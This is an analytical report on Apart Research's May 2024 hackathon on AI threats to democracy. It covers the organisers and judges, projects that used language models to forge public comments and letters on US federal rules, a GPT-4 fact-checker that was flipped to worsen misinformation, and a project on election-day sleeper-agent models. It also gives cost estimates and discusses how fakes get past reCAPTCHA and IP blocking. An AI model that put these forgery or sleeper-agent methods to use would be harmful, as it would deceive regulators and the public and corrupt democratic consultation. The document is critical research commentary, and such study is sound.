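# Apart Research's AI and Democracy hackathon, May 2024

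## The event: aims, organisers, judges, numbers and aftermath

The AI x Democracy hackathon was a research event on how artificial intelligence (AI) could damage elections and other democratic processes. Apart Research, a non-profit that organises short research events on AI safety, ran it from 3 to 5 May 2024, online and at nine sites in Europe, Africa and Vietnam. Teams had the weekend to build a working example of a harmful use of AI and write it up. Kran (2024), in *Results from the AI x Democracy Research Sprint*, counted 153 signups, about 60 people who submitted work, and 23 finished entries, four of which won. All four winners worked with large language models ("models" for short), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply to a prompt.

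The event has several names. Apart used "AI x Democracy" both when it announced the weekend and when it published the results, so that is the most likely official name. *Artificial Advocates* (Patterson, Dolan and colleagues, 2024), one of the winning reports, has "Democracy x AI Hackathon" in its footer, and "AI and Democracy: Demonstrating the Risks" is also in use.

### Apart Research and its sprints

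Apart had been running similar weekend events since November 2022. It calls them research sprints, or hackathons. Small teams spend a few days carrying out a pilot study and writing a report, which judges then review. In a funding application from around the start of 2024, Apart Research reported 19 sprints, 1,248 participants and 209 projects, an average of about 66 people and 11 projects per event. The democracy hackathon had 23 entries, about twice the average number of projects. Esben Kran directed the organisation, with Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier as co-director. Some of the early money came from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, which recommended two grants totalling $130,050 for four hackathons on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

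Apart uses the sprints to recruit people as well as to produce research. It wanted people from outside the field, told newcomers that they needed no experience, and gave them starter code. Participants reported an average shift of 9.15 percentage points towards working on AI safety. Strong teams could go on to the Apart Lab fellowship, three to six months of online mentoring meant to end in an academic paper. Teams therefore had to say something about AI and also show that they could do research. With those two aims and only a weekend to work, they could not be expected to produce settled findings, and Kran describes the sprints as "fast-paced pilot experimentation".

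### What the organisers asked for

The organisers complained that hardly anyone had demonstrated concrete risks from AI to democracy, even though they thought some of the largest risks involved democratic institutions. They asked for projects that started from a real threat model, meaning an account of who could cause a harm, by what steps and with what effect. Each team would build a working example to show that a harmful use of AI was possible, then extrapolate the risk into the late 2020s. The organisers reasoned that decision-makers would take notice and countermeasures would follow. They also hoped the results would help people who test models for dangerous capabilities.

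That reasoning has a weakness. A demonstration can establish that an attack works and roughly what it costs, but someone then has to show it to the people who write the rules and persuade them to act, and this was left to whoever picked up the work. The organisers named no legislature, election authority or agency that had agreed to look at the results, and Kran's results post six weeks later didn't mention any briefing of officials.

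To get teams started, the organisers offered three sample ideas:

- a model with a sleeper agent inside it that wakes on election day, a sleeper agent being a model trained to behave normally until a set trigger appears and harmfully after that;
- AI agents trained to skew poll results, so that a policy looks more popular than it is;
- a model that drafts uncontroversial legislative proposals whose side effects reach into more contentious policy.

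The first idea is the most technically demanding, but a team can fine-tune an existing model instead of building one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. This is easiest with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. That openness also makes such models hard to police, because a developer cannot recall a copy once someone has downloaded it.

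Teams could have one to five members. The programme opened at 7 pm Central European time on the Friday and submissions closed 57 hours later, at 4 am on the Monday. The first hour and a half was for an introduction, a talk and forming teams. Each team submitted a PDF. *Artificial Advocates* is a fair example of the format, with a single page under the headings Threat, Demonstration, Future and Mitigation, followed by a much longer appendix containing the prompts, survey design and cost estimates. The four headings closely follow the organisers' request. They leave very little room for argument on the first page, so readers need the appendix to judge how far to trust a result.

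The hackathon asked participants to build attacks, and the organisers acknowledged that some projects could do harm if shared carelessly. They asked teams to propose concrete countermeasures and said that Apart's Responsible Disclosure Policy covered everything that came out of its events. In its funding application, Apart had listed releasing work that helps dangerous capabilities more than safety as one way the organisation could fail, and gave internal and external review as its safeguard. A good deal of the work was still made public. Kran's post links to code for all four winners, and the appendix of *Artificial Advocates* includes full prompts, a code repository and the address of a working prototype.

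Apart's later rules are more specific. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for an April 2026 event under which reviewers check submissions for hazardous information before release and hold back code or data that would make misuse easier. The organisers also ruled out tracks that would have attacked biosafety measures directly. The stakes are higher in biology, so a tool for forging letters to a government department may not deserve the same treatment.

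### Sites, speakers and judges

The nine sites were London, Groningen, Copenhagen, Gothenburg, Ho Chi Minh City, Hanoi, Cape Town, Johannesburg and one in Kenya. Kran thanks six local hosts: AI Safety Groningen, the effective altruism group EA Denmark, AI Safety Gothenburg, the Equiano Institute, the Vietnam AI safety community and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA).

Hosts adapted the theme to their audiences. In the Netherlands, AISIG's *Hackathon* invited students of AI and of law to work on how AI affects legal systems. The African event was titled "AI and Democracy in Africa". Its invitation, Equiano Institute and Apart Research's *Hackathon*, emphasises public deliberation and the use of AI in digital public infrastructure, the shared systems through which a state deals with its citizens. It also mentions the many elections due soon, in a setting already full of fake news, cybercrime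 and polarisation. None of the four winning projects addresses the use of AI in digital public infrastructure.

Alice Gatti of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, opened the weekend with a keynote on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which tests how much hazardous knowledge a model has. On the second day, the researcher Simon Lermen spoke about "bad agents", or getting current models to misbehave when they act on a user's behalf instead of only answering questions. His subjects included mass spear-phishing, in which a model writes fraudulent messages tailored to each victim.

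Lermen was also a judge, along with Nina Rimsky of the AI company Anthropic, Konrad Seifert of the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, Andrey Anurin, and Apart's leadership. Bart Bussmann also left review comments, though Kran does not list him as a judge. Reports were due before dawn on Monday and the award ceremony was scheduled for Wednesday afternoon, leaving reviewers only about 61 hours for 23 reports.

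Kran published two short, warm comments on each winner, and most of the advice in them is about the next experiment to run. None is from Seifert, the only judge from a governance institute, so the public record of the judging is almost entirely about whether the projects work and how to test them better. The comments rarely address whether an attack would change an election or a regulation. The post gives no scores or criteria. A win therefore means that a few capable reviewers liked a pilot study, which is worth something, but much less than peer review.

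### Entries and prizes

Of the 153 people who signed up, roughly 40 per cent submitted work, with between two and three people per entry. That seems normal for Apart. An earlier sprint with the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems interact, drew more than 150 signups and 21 submissions.

The prizes totalled $2,000, with up to $1,000 for a single team, and Kran says that they were "supported by ACX". ACX is Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog and the name of his grants programme. In *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024), published a few months before the hackathon, Alexander announced $59,000 to Kran for Apart Research, which he described as a group that "incubates and facilitates AI alignment researchers". Manifund, the platform that paid out the grants, lists the same sum and much the same purpose in *ACX Grants 2024*. Neither source mentions prizes or democracy.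 The $2,000 was therefore most likely a small part of a general grant, not a sponsorship of this event by Alexander.

Kran lists the four winners without ranking them:

- *Beyond Refusal*, by Kyle Gabriel Reynoso, Ivan Enclonar and Lexley Maree Villasis, red-teamed unlearning. To red-team a system or a safety claim is to test it by trying to make it fail, and unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model while keeping the rest.
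- *Jekyll and HAIde*, by Mayowa Osibodu, is a tool that finds misinformation (false or misleading content) in a text and then writes one reply to correct it and another to make it worse. Spread on purpose to deceive, such content counts as disinformation.
- *Artificial Advocates*, by Sam Patterson, Jeremy Dolan, Simon Wisdom and a fourth member named only as Maten, forged public comments on proposed US federal rules.
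- *Unleashing Sleeper Agents*, by Nora Petrova and Jord Nguyen, explored models that start spreading misinformation near an election.

The organisers' suggestions clearly influenced this list. A sleeper agent for election day had been their first example. *Beyond Refusal* takes its subject from the benchmark in Gatti's keynote, and has little to do with democracy except in the broad sense that weapons threaten any society. The community was also small. Nguyen hosted the Vietnamese site as well, and Apart had advertised this hackathon with praise from Petrova, who had taken part in an earlier one. None of this counts against the work, but the entries are a poor guide to which threats to democracy matter most, because the teams were partly responding to the organisers' examples.

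Kran singled out four more entries, describing each in a line. *LEGISLaiTOR: A tool for jailbreaking the legislative process* considers what follows when legislatures use AI tools. Jailbreaking usually means getting a model to ignore its own restrictions, but here the restrictions are those on lawmaking. The project resembles the organisers' third suggestion, the innocuous bill with side effects. In *AI Misinformation and Threats to Democratic Rights*, the attacker is an autocratic regime that uses models to spread falsehoods about current events, rather than an outside manipulator as in *Artificial Advocates*. A regime already controls much of what its citizens read, and the remedy Patterson and colleagues recommend, verifying who is speaking, would do little against a state that lies under its own name.

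*No place is safe* is about privacy. AI crawlers, which move through online spaces by themselves, get into private communities and extract what members have written. The worry for democracy is presumably about organisers, dissidents or party members who think they are talking among themselves. *WMDP-Defense: Weapons of Mass Disruption* extends the WMDP benchmark and forecasts what AI will be able to do in cyberattack and defence. It uses agent-based modelling, which simulates many separate actors to see what their interaction produces, and parametric modelling, which fits a curve with a few adjustable numbers. Of these four papers, it appears to follow the request for extrapolation most closely.

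Kran describes each of the four entries in a single line and gives no results, so the descriptions show only what people thought was worth building. No publication can be traced to any of the 19 non-winning entries, including these four.

### From the weekend to later work

The organisers cited EscalAItion, from an earlier hackathon, as an example of what a sprint project could become. It found that language models tended to escalate in simulated military scenarios. After further research, the project led to a paper accepted at a workshop on multi-agent security at NeurIPS 2023, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The sprint with the Cooperative AI Foundation, which was similar in size to the democracy hackathon, led to two NeurIPS workshop papers. Two months before the democracy event, Apart ran the Code Red Hackathon with METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can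 do. Apart Research reported that ten of the hackathon's 168 participants became fellows, and that NeurIPS workshops accepted two of their five projects within six months. These were original projects begun during the fellowship, not write-ups of what the teams had made over the weekend.

Few hackathon entries become papers. In *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent*, JaimeRV (2025) gives Apart's totals up to November 2025 as more than 5,000 participants in 45 hackathons, 485 reports, 105 fellows and 22 peer-reviewed publications. That is one paper for every 22 reports, and the true rate must be lower because some of the papers began in the fellowship. At that rate, a weekend with 23 entries could be expected to produce one paper at best, so the lack of later papers from the non-winning entries is little evidence of their quality.

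Continuing a project after the hackathon was also harder in May 2024 than it later became, because teams that didn't get into the fellowship were on their own. At the end of that year, Apart added the Studio, a stage of four to six weeks in which a team develops its weekend idea into a research proposal.

Apart went on to hold other events on related themes. In June 2024 it ran a hackathon on detecting deception by AI systems with Apollo Research, a group that studies such deception. Another event, co-organised with CivAI, invited interactive demonstrations of AI capabilities and risks. CivAI is a non-profit that presents demonstrations of this kind to policymakers around the United States, according to CivAI and Apart Research's *Hackathon*. Its involvement partly addressed the weak link in the original plan by giving good entries a possible route to policymakers. The invitation to the London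 site, Safe AI London and Apart Research's *Hackathon*, asked for "visceral" demonstrations, which was more open about the aim of persuasion than anything the democracy organisers had written.

The closest successor is the AI Manipulation hackathon of 9 to 11 January 2026. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report more than 500 participants and 70 projects from 26 countries. That is about seven people per project, almost the same ratio as in May 2024. Apart Research now wanted tools to measure, detect and defend against manipulation by AI systems, whereas for the democracy hackathon it had mostly asked for attacks. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies misinformation and the correction of beliefs through dialogue with AI, gave the keynote. Apart Research's *Opening Keynote* presents such defences as deciding whether AI influence strengthens democracy or erodes it. The prize money was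 still $2,000, but the best teams were now also invited to show posters at a workshop in Paris the following month.

Apart nearly ran out of money in 2025. It warned in an appeal that its work would stop that June without immediate funding. Alexander noted in his follow-up on past grants, *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, that Apart had sent no update and seemed to urgently need funds. Apart survived, and by November 2025 it had about four full-time staff and Kran was no longer its chief executive. JaimeRV estimated that one more hackathon would cost roughly $12,500.

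Apart Research's latest totals, on a page from January 2026, are more than 6,000 participants, 55 events and still 22 papers. That is ten more events in about two months, whereas Apart had run only five between June and November, so the November and January counts probably include different things.

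## Forged comments on US federal rules

### An open channel

Congress leaves much of the detail of American law to federal agencies, which write it into regulations, or "rules". Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and let interested people respond in writing. The act exempts interpretative rules, policy statements and cases where the agency has good cause to skip this step (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*). Courts expect agencies to consider and answer significant comments, as Max Weiss noted in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*. Most agencies collect comments through Regulations.gov, where anyone can type a comment and submit it, and some agencies accept anonymous comments.

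Marcum and Paine, who both used to handle public comments in federal jobs, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the Act doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. A flood of fake comments can still do damage, because officials have to read them and the few comments with useful information get harder to find.

The best-known flood of fake comments on a federal rule did not require AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or favouring particular websites. New York's attorney general found that 18 million were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). A broadband industry coalition had paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million of the fake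 comments. The campaign's contractors used real consumers' names without their consent, though investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud. A 19-year-old student supporting net neutrality used automated software to submit another 7.7 million comments under fake names.

A program generated many of the 2017 fakes by swapping synonyms in templates, so analysts could pick them out afterwards. Weiss, then a Harvard undergraduate, wanted to know what would happen if every fake was different. In October 2019 he fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 18,896 comments about proposals to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A program then submitted 1,001 of the model's comments to a federal consultation on Idaho's Medicaid plans, making up 55.3 per cent of all the comments received.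 Weiss also paid 108 people, who had first passed a test on obvious examples, to sort a sample of comments into real and fake. They were right 49.63 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Once the consultation closed, Weiss told the agency which comments were fake and withdrew them. He told the Harvard Gazette that his aim was to make agencies understand the consequences of their policies (*Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments*, 2020).

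So the basic point was four and a half years old when the hackathon began. *Artificial Advocates* could still add a current measure of how little effort the attack took. It also tried forging letters from organisations, which Weiss had not done.

### Invented citizens and borrowed letterheads

For the first attack, Patterson and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Software made up a person's name, age and home town, and the model wrote a short life story, then a comment in that person's voice. The team randomly varied the stance, tone and length, and how much information the model had about the proposed rule. Each time, they also gave the model three real comments to imitate. One invented citizen, a 55-year-old widow who runs a diner in a shrinking Nevada town, supported student debt relief, writing as a single parent who had watched young people leave. The team produced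 hundreds of comments for less than a dollar, at about six seconds each.

The model needed no fine-tuning and nobody had to weed out bad comments. Weiss had read 2,082 GPT-2 comments and thrown away about half.

For the second attack, the team aimed for quality and built a web tool that takes the number of a proposed rule, the name of a company or industry and the interest it wants to protect. Claude, Anthropic's model, summarises the proposal and drafts a response, and the tool lays out the response as a PDF with the organisation's logo at the top. The summary also covers who else has a stake in the rule and what they are likely to want, which would help a forger choose whom to impersonate. Patterson and colleagues cite Carpenter (2022), who found that polished submissions like these are more likely to get officials' attention and to change the final text.

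If the law gives weight to arguments and none to numbers, the forged letter is the more worrying of the two attacks, but it also has less evidence behind it. The team showed sample output but didn't test the letters on anyone, so nobody knows whether a specialist at an agency would believe one. One of the real letters the team used as a model was from an airline. It discussed inspections of engine inlets and cited individual service bulletins by number. A language model working from a summary of the rule would have to invent details like that, and an engineer could check them. Unlike an invented person, a real organisation can also disown a letter once the agency posts it, provided someone there notices.

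### What the survey found

The survey covered only the first attack. The team downloaded 1,821 real comments on a proposed student debt relief rule, dropped the anonymous ones and any over 184 words, and picked five at random. It also picked five at random from a batch of 125 AI comments. The team asked participants to imagine they were policymakers, warned them that some comments might be AI-generated, and randomly assigned them to read either human comments only or a mixture. Sixty people started the survey and 38 finished it.

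| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Human comments | AI comments | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seems AI-written | 3.62 | 4.30 | -2.588 |
| Would influence my decision | 2.82 | 2.32 | 1.176 |

The t-value is the difference between two averages divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Statisticians usually call a difference significant at the 5 per cent level when the t-value is above roughly 2 or below roughly -2, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty. The first row meets this threshold, unlike the second.

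On the actual scale, 4 means "could be either", so readers leaned slightly the right way on both kinds of comment. The report's first page wrongly gives the scale as 0 to 7, which would put the midpoint at 3.5 and make it seem that readers found the human comments slightly machine-like.

Patterson and colleagues concluded that participants "struggled" to tell the comments apart, while the abstract in Kran's results post calls the fakes "indistinguishable". "Struggled" is fair, since an official could hardly throw out a comment for scoring 4.3 out of 7. But "indistinguishable" is wrong on the team's own numbers, because the gap in ratings is about nine-tenths of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely ratings spread), which most researchers would call large.

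Some of that gap may come from a careless mistake, since the software made up the towns as well as the people. The survey's AI comments came from places such as New Tamaraville, Wisconsin, and Deborahbury, California, and a map would have shown that these towns don't exist. An attacker could fix this in minutes with a list of real towns, and the comments might then be harder to spot than the survey suggests.

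Patterson and colleagues don't give the size of each group, but their published averages, standard deviations and t-values fit 36 people rating the human comments and 10 rating the AI ones. That implies 26 people in one group and 10 in the mixed group. A fair coin would split 36 people at least that unevenly only about once in ninety tries. Either the assignment wasn't even or people in the mixed group, who probably had more to read, gave up more often. If they gave up more often, the two groups of finishers may have differed before they read anything, and random assignment no longer makes them comparable.

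People who read a mix of human and AI comments rated their support for debt relief 1.29 points lower than people who read only human comments (t = -1.790, significant only at the 10 per cent level). Yet four of the five AI comments favoured debt relief, so if the effect is real, the forged support backfired. Readers who suspected fakes may have begun to distrust all the comments. The mixed group did find the human comments less persuasive, by 0.44 points, but that difference is well within chance. If fakes do cause such distrust, a flood of them would hurt whichever side they claimed to support, and an attacker could exploit this by forging clumsy support for the other side. But a sample of ten people is too small to establish any of this. The survey also asked for opinions both before and after reading, and the team doesn't say whether the 1.29-point difference accounts for each group's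 initial views.

The team called its sample "too small to do meaningful statistical inference" and the evidence suggestive at most. Its reviewers were less cautious. Bart Bussmann found the demonstration convincing and thought the survey showed the threat already existed. Kran told the team they could write up the study and submit it as a paper, "since you have enough of a sample size". The team was right that the sample was too small, and a publishable version would need a few hundred readers and far more than five comments of each kind, because a result from ten comments may be specific to those ten. The team doesn't appear to have published a follow-up.

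Weiss's survey is stronger evidence that machine-written comments can pass as human. It had more raters, used fifty comments of each kind, and offered participants a bonus for accuracy. They identified only 31 per cent of the machine-written comments. Weiss hand-picked the GPT-2 comments, while Patterson and colleagues used Llama 3's without selecting the best, which may explain why the much weaker model did better in 2019 than Llama 3 did in 2024.

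### What a flood would cost

Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a word or part of one. Patterson and colleagues put the average human comment on the debt rule at 147 words, or about 185 tokens. Generating one comment for each of the 26,942 the rule had drawn would take about 5 million tokens. At $2.75 per million, that would cost roughly $14, so the team's figure of "less than $15" is right.

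The report's second figure, "less than $1,600", is too low. Regulations.gov posted 3.85 million comments in 2023, and the same calculation gives about 712 million tokens and a bill of about $1,960. The team probably multiplied by 147 words per comment instead of 185 tokens, which gives $1,556. They also left out the life stories. The provider charges for those tokens too, and the life story they printed is longer than an average comment, so the real bill would be about double.

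The cost of writing fake comments is no obstacle, since matching every comment submitted in a year would cost only $4,000. The 2017 broadband campaign paid about 49 cents per fake comment, while Llama 3 could write one for about a twentieth of a cent. Most attackers wouldn't need millions of comments. The average proposal open for comment in 2023 received 446, which an attacker could match for 23 cents. The typical proposal must have received fewer, because a few enormous cases pull up the average.

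But the sum covers only writing the comments, not submitting them. In February 2021, GSA, the federal agency that runs Regulations.gov, added reCAPTCHA, a test meant to admit only humans. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Revamping Regulations.gov*, selected users could still submit comments automatically through a separate software interface. Weiss thought such tests were worth having, even though people always find ways around them, because they slow an attack and a burst of failed attempts can alert the agency. Patterson and colleagues described the barriers to commenting as very low and didn't estimate the cost of getting past reCAPTCHA.

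Kran suggested watching instead for many messages from similar IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet. The Medicaid site had earlier blocked Weiss's address after 897 comments, and the program sent the other 104 through 20 addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. This defence can also block legitimate commenters, such as members of a campaign who all write from one building.

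### Comment campaigns since the hackathon

The clearest later cases come from California's regional air-quality agencies rather than the federal government. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast district, which covers much of greater Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against new fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the fees, though such business usually draws a handful of comments. CiviClick, which sells an "AI-powered" advocacy platform, generated the emails, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

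That headline is stronger than the evidence. Agency staff wrote to about 175 of the supposed senders, as Planning Magazine reported, and only five answered. Three knew nothing about the emails and two confirmed theirs. Five replies are too few to show how many people took part by approving a letter, even one drafted by software, and how many had their names forged on letters they had never heard of. The agency never established that AI had written the emails, and CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people in the region to get them. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. The board was also under pressure from a federal prosecutor, who had threatened to go to court over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Environmental and health groups have asked for an official investigation, according to Canary Media's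 *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*.

A much smaller campaign may have swayed regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company that uses AI sent the region's air district at least 85 letters about a rule to phase out gas water heaters. The Bay Area Council, a business group, was paying the company. District staff noted the local opposition and recommended delaying the rule by a year. The oil company Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the same quarter, but neither has explained what the money was for.

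The federal evidence is mixed. *IRS blitzed with AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules* (Cohn, July 2026) describes the US tax authority and the Treasury as overwhelmed by comments, many of them AI-generated. For *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, the Technology Policy Institute ran all 144 comments from two FCC proceedings through a detection program, which classed only two as fully AI-written. Detectors make mistakes, however, and both proceedings were technical ones that attracted mainly companies and trade groups. The institute acknowledges that a flood is more likely where the number of comments can pass for public support. AI-written responses have also become a burden in federal purchasing, and *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that officials are organising a government-wide effort against them. Those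 responses are answers to market research, mostly from would-be suppliers, so they are weak evidence about forged public opinion.

Until recently, inflating the comment count on a proposal was easier than forging comments. The form on Regulations.gov asked how many people an attached file represented and added whatever number the user typed, up to 999,999, to the public count. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on one proposal, and its count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a controversial rule about federal grants when the true figure was about 164,000. GSA removed the question in September 2026.

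### Checking who is speaking

Patterson and colleagues expected AI detectors to fail as models improve, so they wanted agencies to verify who sends a comment instead. One example they gave was the European Union's Transparency Register, a public list of organisations and people who try to influence EU policy. Such a register could help against forged company letters but would do little about invented citizens, who are not lobbyists and wouldn't be on it. The team also insisted that any system leave room for people without connections and avoid biometric checks.

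Weiss had described a lighter option, in which the website sends a code to an email address or phone number and accepts the comment only when the sender types it back. A determined attacker can acquire thousands of addresses, but this takes work and leaves a trail for investigators. The check also burdens people who have reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee commenting on a rule that affects their employer. Weiss proposed still accepting anonymous comments but labeling them as such. That seems about right for federal rules, since an unsigned comment with a good argument is still useful to an agency that is supposed to weigh arguments. The South Coast district is considering a requirement for human verification. Its experience suggests checking people as they submit, because hardly anyone replies when contacted afterwards.

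In August 2025 GSA took the blunter step of shutting off the interface that let outside groups collect comments on their own websites and submit them, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025). In *No Comment*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Skerry argues that this favours corporations and their lobbyists, who already know how to use the site. It would also be a poor defence against forgery, because the interface was for approved users, whom GSA could identify, and a forger can still use the ordinary form.

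California excluded AI systems from the definition of a "person" in several state acts, including those on public records and open meetings, through a bill that completed its passage on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). Analysts for the California State Assembly presented the bill as a tool against fraudulent participation, while noting that AI also helps people with disabilities and others who struggle to take part. The Sierra Club's California branch and the League of California Cities supported the bill and Oakland Privacy opposed it, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature (2026). The law gives an agency grounds to ignore a comment that it knows came from a machine, but forged comments arrive under human names, so the agency still has to find out which ones a machine wrote.

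### Publishing a working tool

Patterson and colleagues put their code and a live version of the letter generator online. The hackathon had a disclosure policy that was meant to cover such risks. Weiss argued for openness in 2019, on the grounds that motivated attackers will find the weakness anyway and keeping quiet only leaves the public unaware of it. But he also tagged his fake comments, reported them to the agency and told readers not to try it themselves. *Artificial Advocates* contains no sign that the team contacted GSA or any other agency before publishing.

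The harm from this tool was probably small, since anyone with access to a good chatbot could already draft such a letter and paste in a logo. Kran even saw a benefit for small businesses, which could use the generator to get their views heard, but that use doesn't require letting people type in someone else's name. The team could have taught readers just as much about the threat by publishing the sample letters and cost figures and showing the working generator only to the officials who run the website.

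## A reversible fact-checker and election-time sleeper agents

Unlike Patterson and colleagues, who set out to build a forgery tool, Mayowa Osibodu built a fact-checker and then showed how easy it was to make it spread misinformation.

### How Jekyll and HAIde works

Osibodu, in *Jekyll and HAIde*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to check short texts such as tweets. GPT-4 first picks out the people, places, events and social movements in the text. The program fetches Wikipedia pages about them, and GPT-4 reads these alongside the text. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Its main advantage here is that Wikipedia covers events more recent than the model's training data. GPT-4 notes what each page adds, so that a person can follow the reasoning, and then gives the text a misinformation score:

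- 0 means no misinformation;
- 1 means that minor facts are wrong but the main point still holds;
- 2 means that major facts are wrong or the text distorts the truth, for example by inventing something or leaving out a crucial detail.

GPT-4 then explains the errors, suggests corrections and writes a friendly note to the author. Osibodu imagined a Twitter bot that would search for misinformed tweets on a topic and reply to them this way.

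In what Osibodu calls black-hat mode, GPT-4 instead writes a follow-up that repeats the errors and makes them slightly worse. Osibodu achieved this just by giving GPT-4 new instructions that misled it about the purpose of the text. On the first page, Osibodu describes changing only the final instruction, but the appendix shows a different opening instruction too. The new opening doesn't ask for a score or a detailed list of errors, so GPT-4 could write the harmful reply without the careful checking that Osibodu thought made it dangerous.

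The checking was unreliable. One of Osibodu's examples was the film producer Harvey Weinstein, whose 2020 conviction in New York an appeal court had overturned earlier in 2024. GPT-4's training data predated the ruling. The Wikipedia page included it, but GPT-4 sometimes ignored the page and treated Weinstein as still serving the original sentence. Osibodu blamed the article's wording, which made the order of events unclear by mentioning the successful appeal before an older 16-year sentence from Los Angeles. A bot with this fault could send a friendly correction to someone who had the facts right. Osibodu doesn't say how often it happened and didn't test the tool on texts with known errors. Kran thought that drawing on Wikipedia made the process "pretty robust", but the Weinstein example seems to contradict this.

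### Does better fact-checking help a liar?

In the subtitle, Osibodu claims much more broadly that models become more effective at worsening misinformation as they get better at spotting it. Kran, in a summary of the project, credits it with demonstrating this. But Osibodu used only one model and one source of facts, and did not show the replies to any readers. The project shows only that the same program can serve both purposes.

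Osibodu also pointed to evidence that chatbots can talk people out of conspiracy theories, and reasoned that they could talk people into them as well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) later confirmed this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had 3,996 Americans each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a model that argued either for or against it. The first of the study's four experiments used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The standard GPT-4o was about as persuasive as this version in both directions.

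Skill at fact-checking could plausibly help a liar. Most of the claims GPT-4o made in support of conspiracy theories were accurate. Even the conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by about 11 points in the first two experiments. The model could select suggestive facts and leave out their context, a tactic Costello and colleagues call paltering. A model that is good at noticing missing context would presumably also be good at leaving it out.

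Outright lying seems to add little persuasive power. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information when arguing about British politics. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on the study, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). In the experiments, persuasiveness depended most on how many checkable claims a model made in the conversation.

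On the other hand, a model that can tell truth from falsehood is easier to restrain. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its arguments for a conspiracy theory raised belief by just 4.6 points, while its arguments against one worked about as well as before. In roughly 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't, and it often argued against the theory once it began to lay out the facts.

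An attacker would leave out any instruction to be truthful, so developers have to build that restraint into the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points when the researchers told it to raise belief. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied in 88 to 97 per cent of conversations. *Beyond Spam Bots*, from NATO StratCom COE, a research centre linked to the military alliance, found a similar spread between models. Requests for misinformation succeeded 5.75 per cent of the time with Claude 4 Sonnet, 74.25 per cent with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and 80 per cent with an open-weight model whose safety training had been deliberately removed. How easily a fact-checker can be reversed may therefore depend more on what its model refuses to do than on how accurate it is.

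A direct test of Osibodu's claim would use the same model to write every reply and vary only the fact-checking. Researchers could give the model a set of false posts with either no analysis of the errors, GPT-4's own analysis, an analysis based on Wikipedia, or an expert list of the errors. The model would then write replies of equal length that reinforce the errors, and the researchers would measure readers' beliefs before and after. If Osibodu is right, belief in the false claims should rise with the quality of the analysis. If replies written without any analysis raise belief just as much, the danger comes from ordinary persuasive writing. Comparing a strong model with a weak one wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because the stronger model probably writes better too.

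Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, reviewing the entry, wanted to know how much the tool would change what people post in public. Costello and colleagues came close to testing this in their fourth experiment. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When a model argued for the theory, the proportion rose by at most 8.8 points, and no increase was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they post than about what they privately believe. If so, the friendly version of Osibodu's bot would have an advantage over the malicious one, at least on topics where sharing a falsehood is embarrassing.

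Either version would probably have a smaller effect than these figures suggest. Costello's participants agreed to a conversation, whereas Osibodu's bot would send a stranger an uninvited reply. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from one.

Kran's advice was mostly about accuracy and cost. Kran suggested using a cheap filter to pick out tweets that make factual claims, so that the expensive model would handle only those, and fine-tuning the tool on data from Birdwatch, Twitter's system that lets users write corrections.

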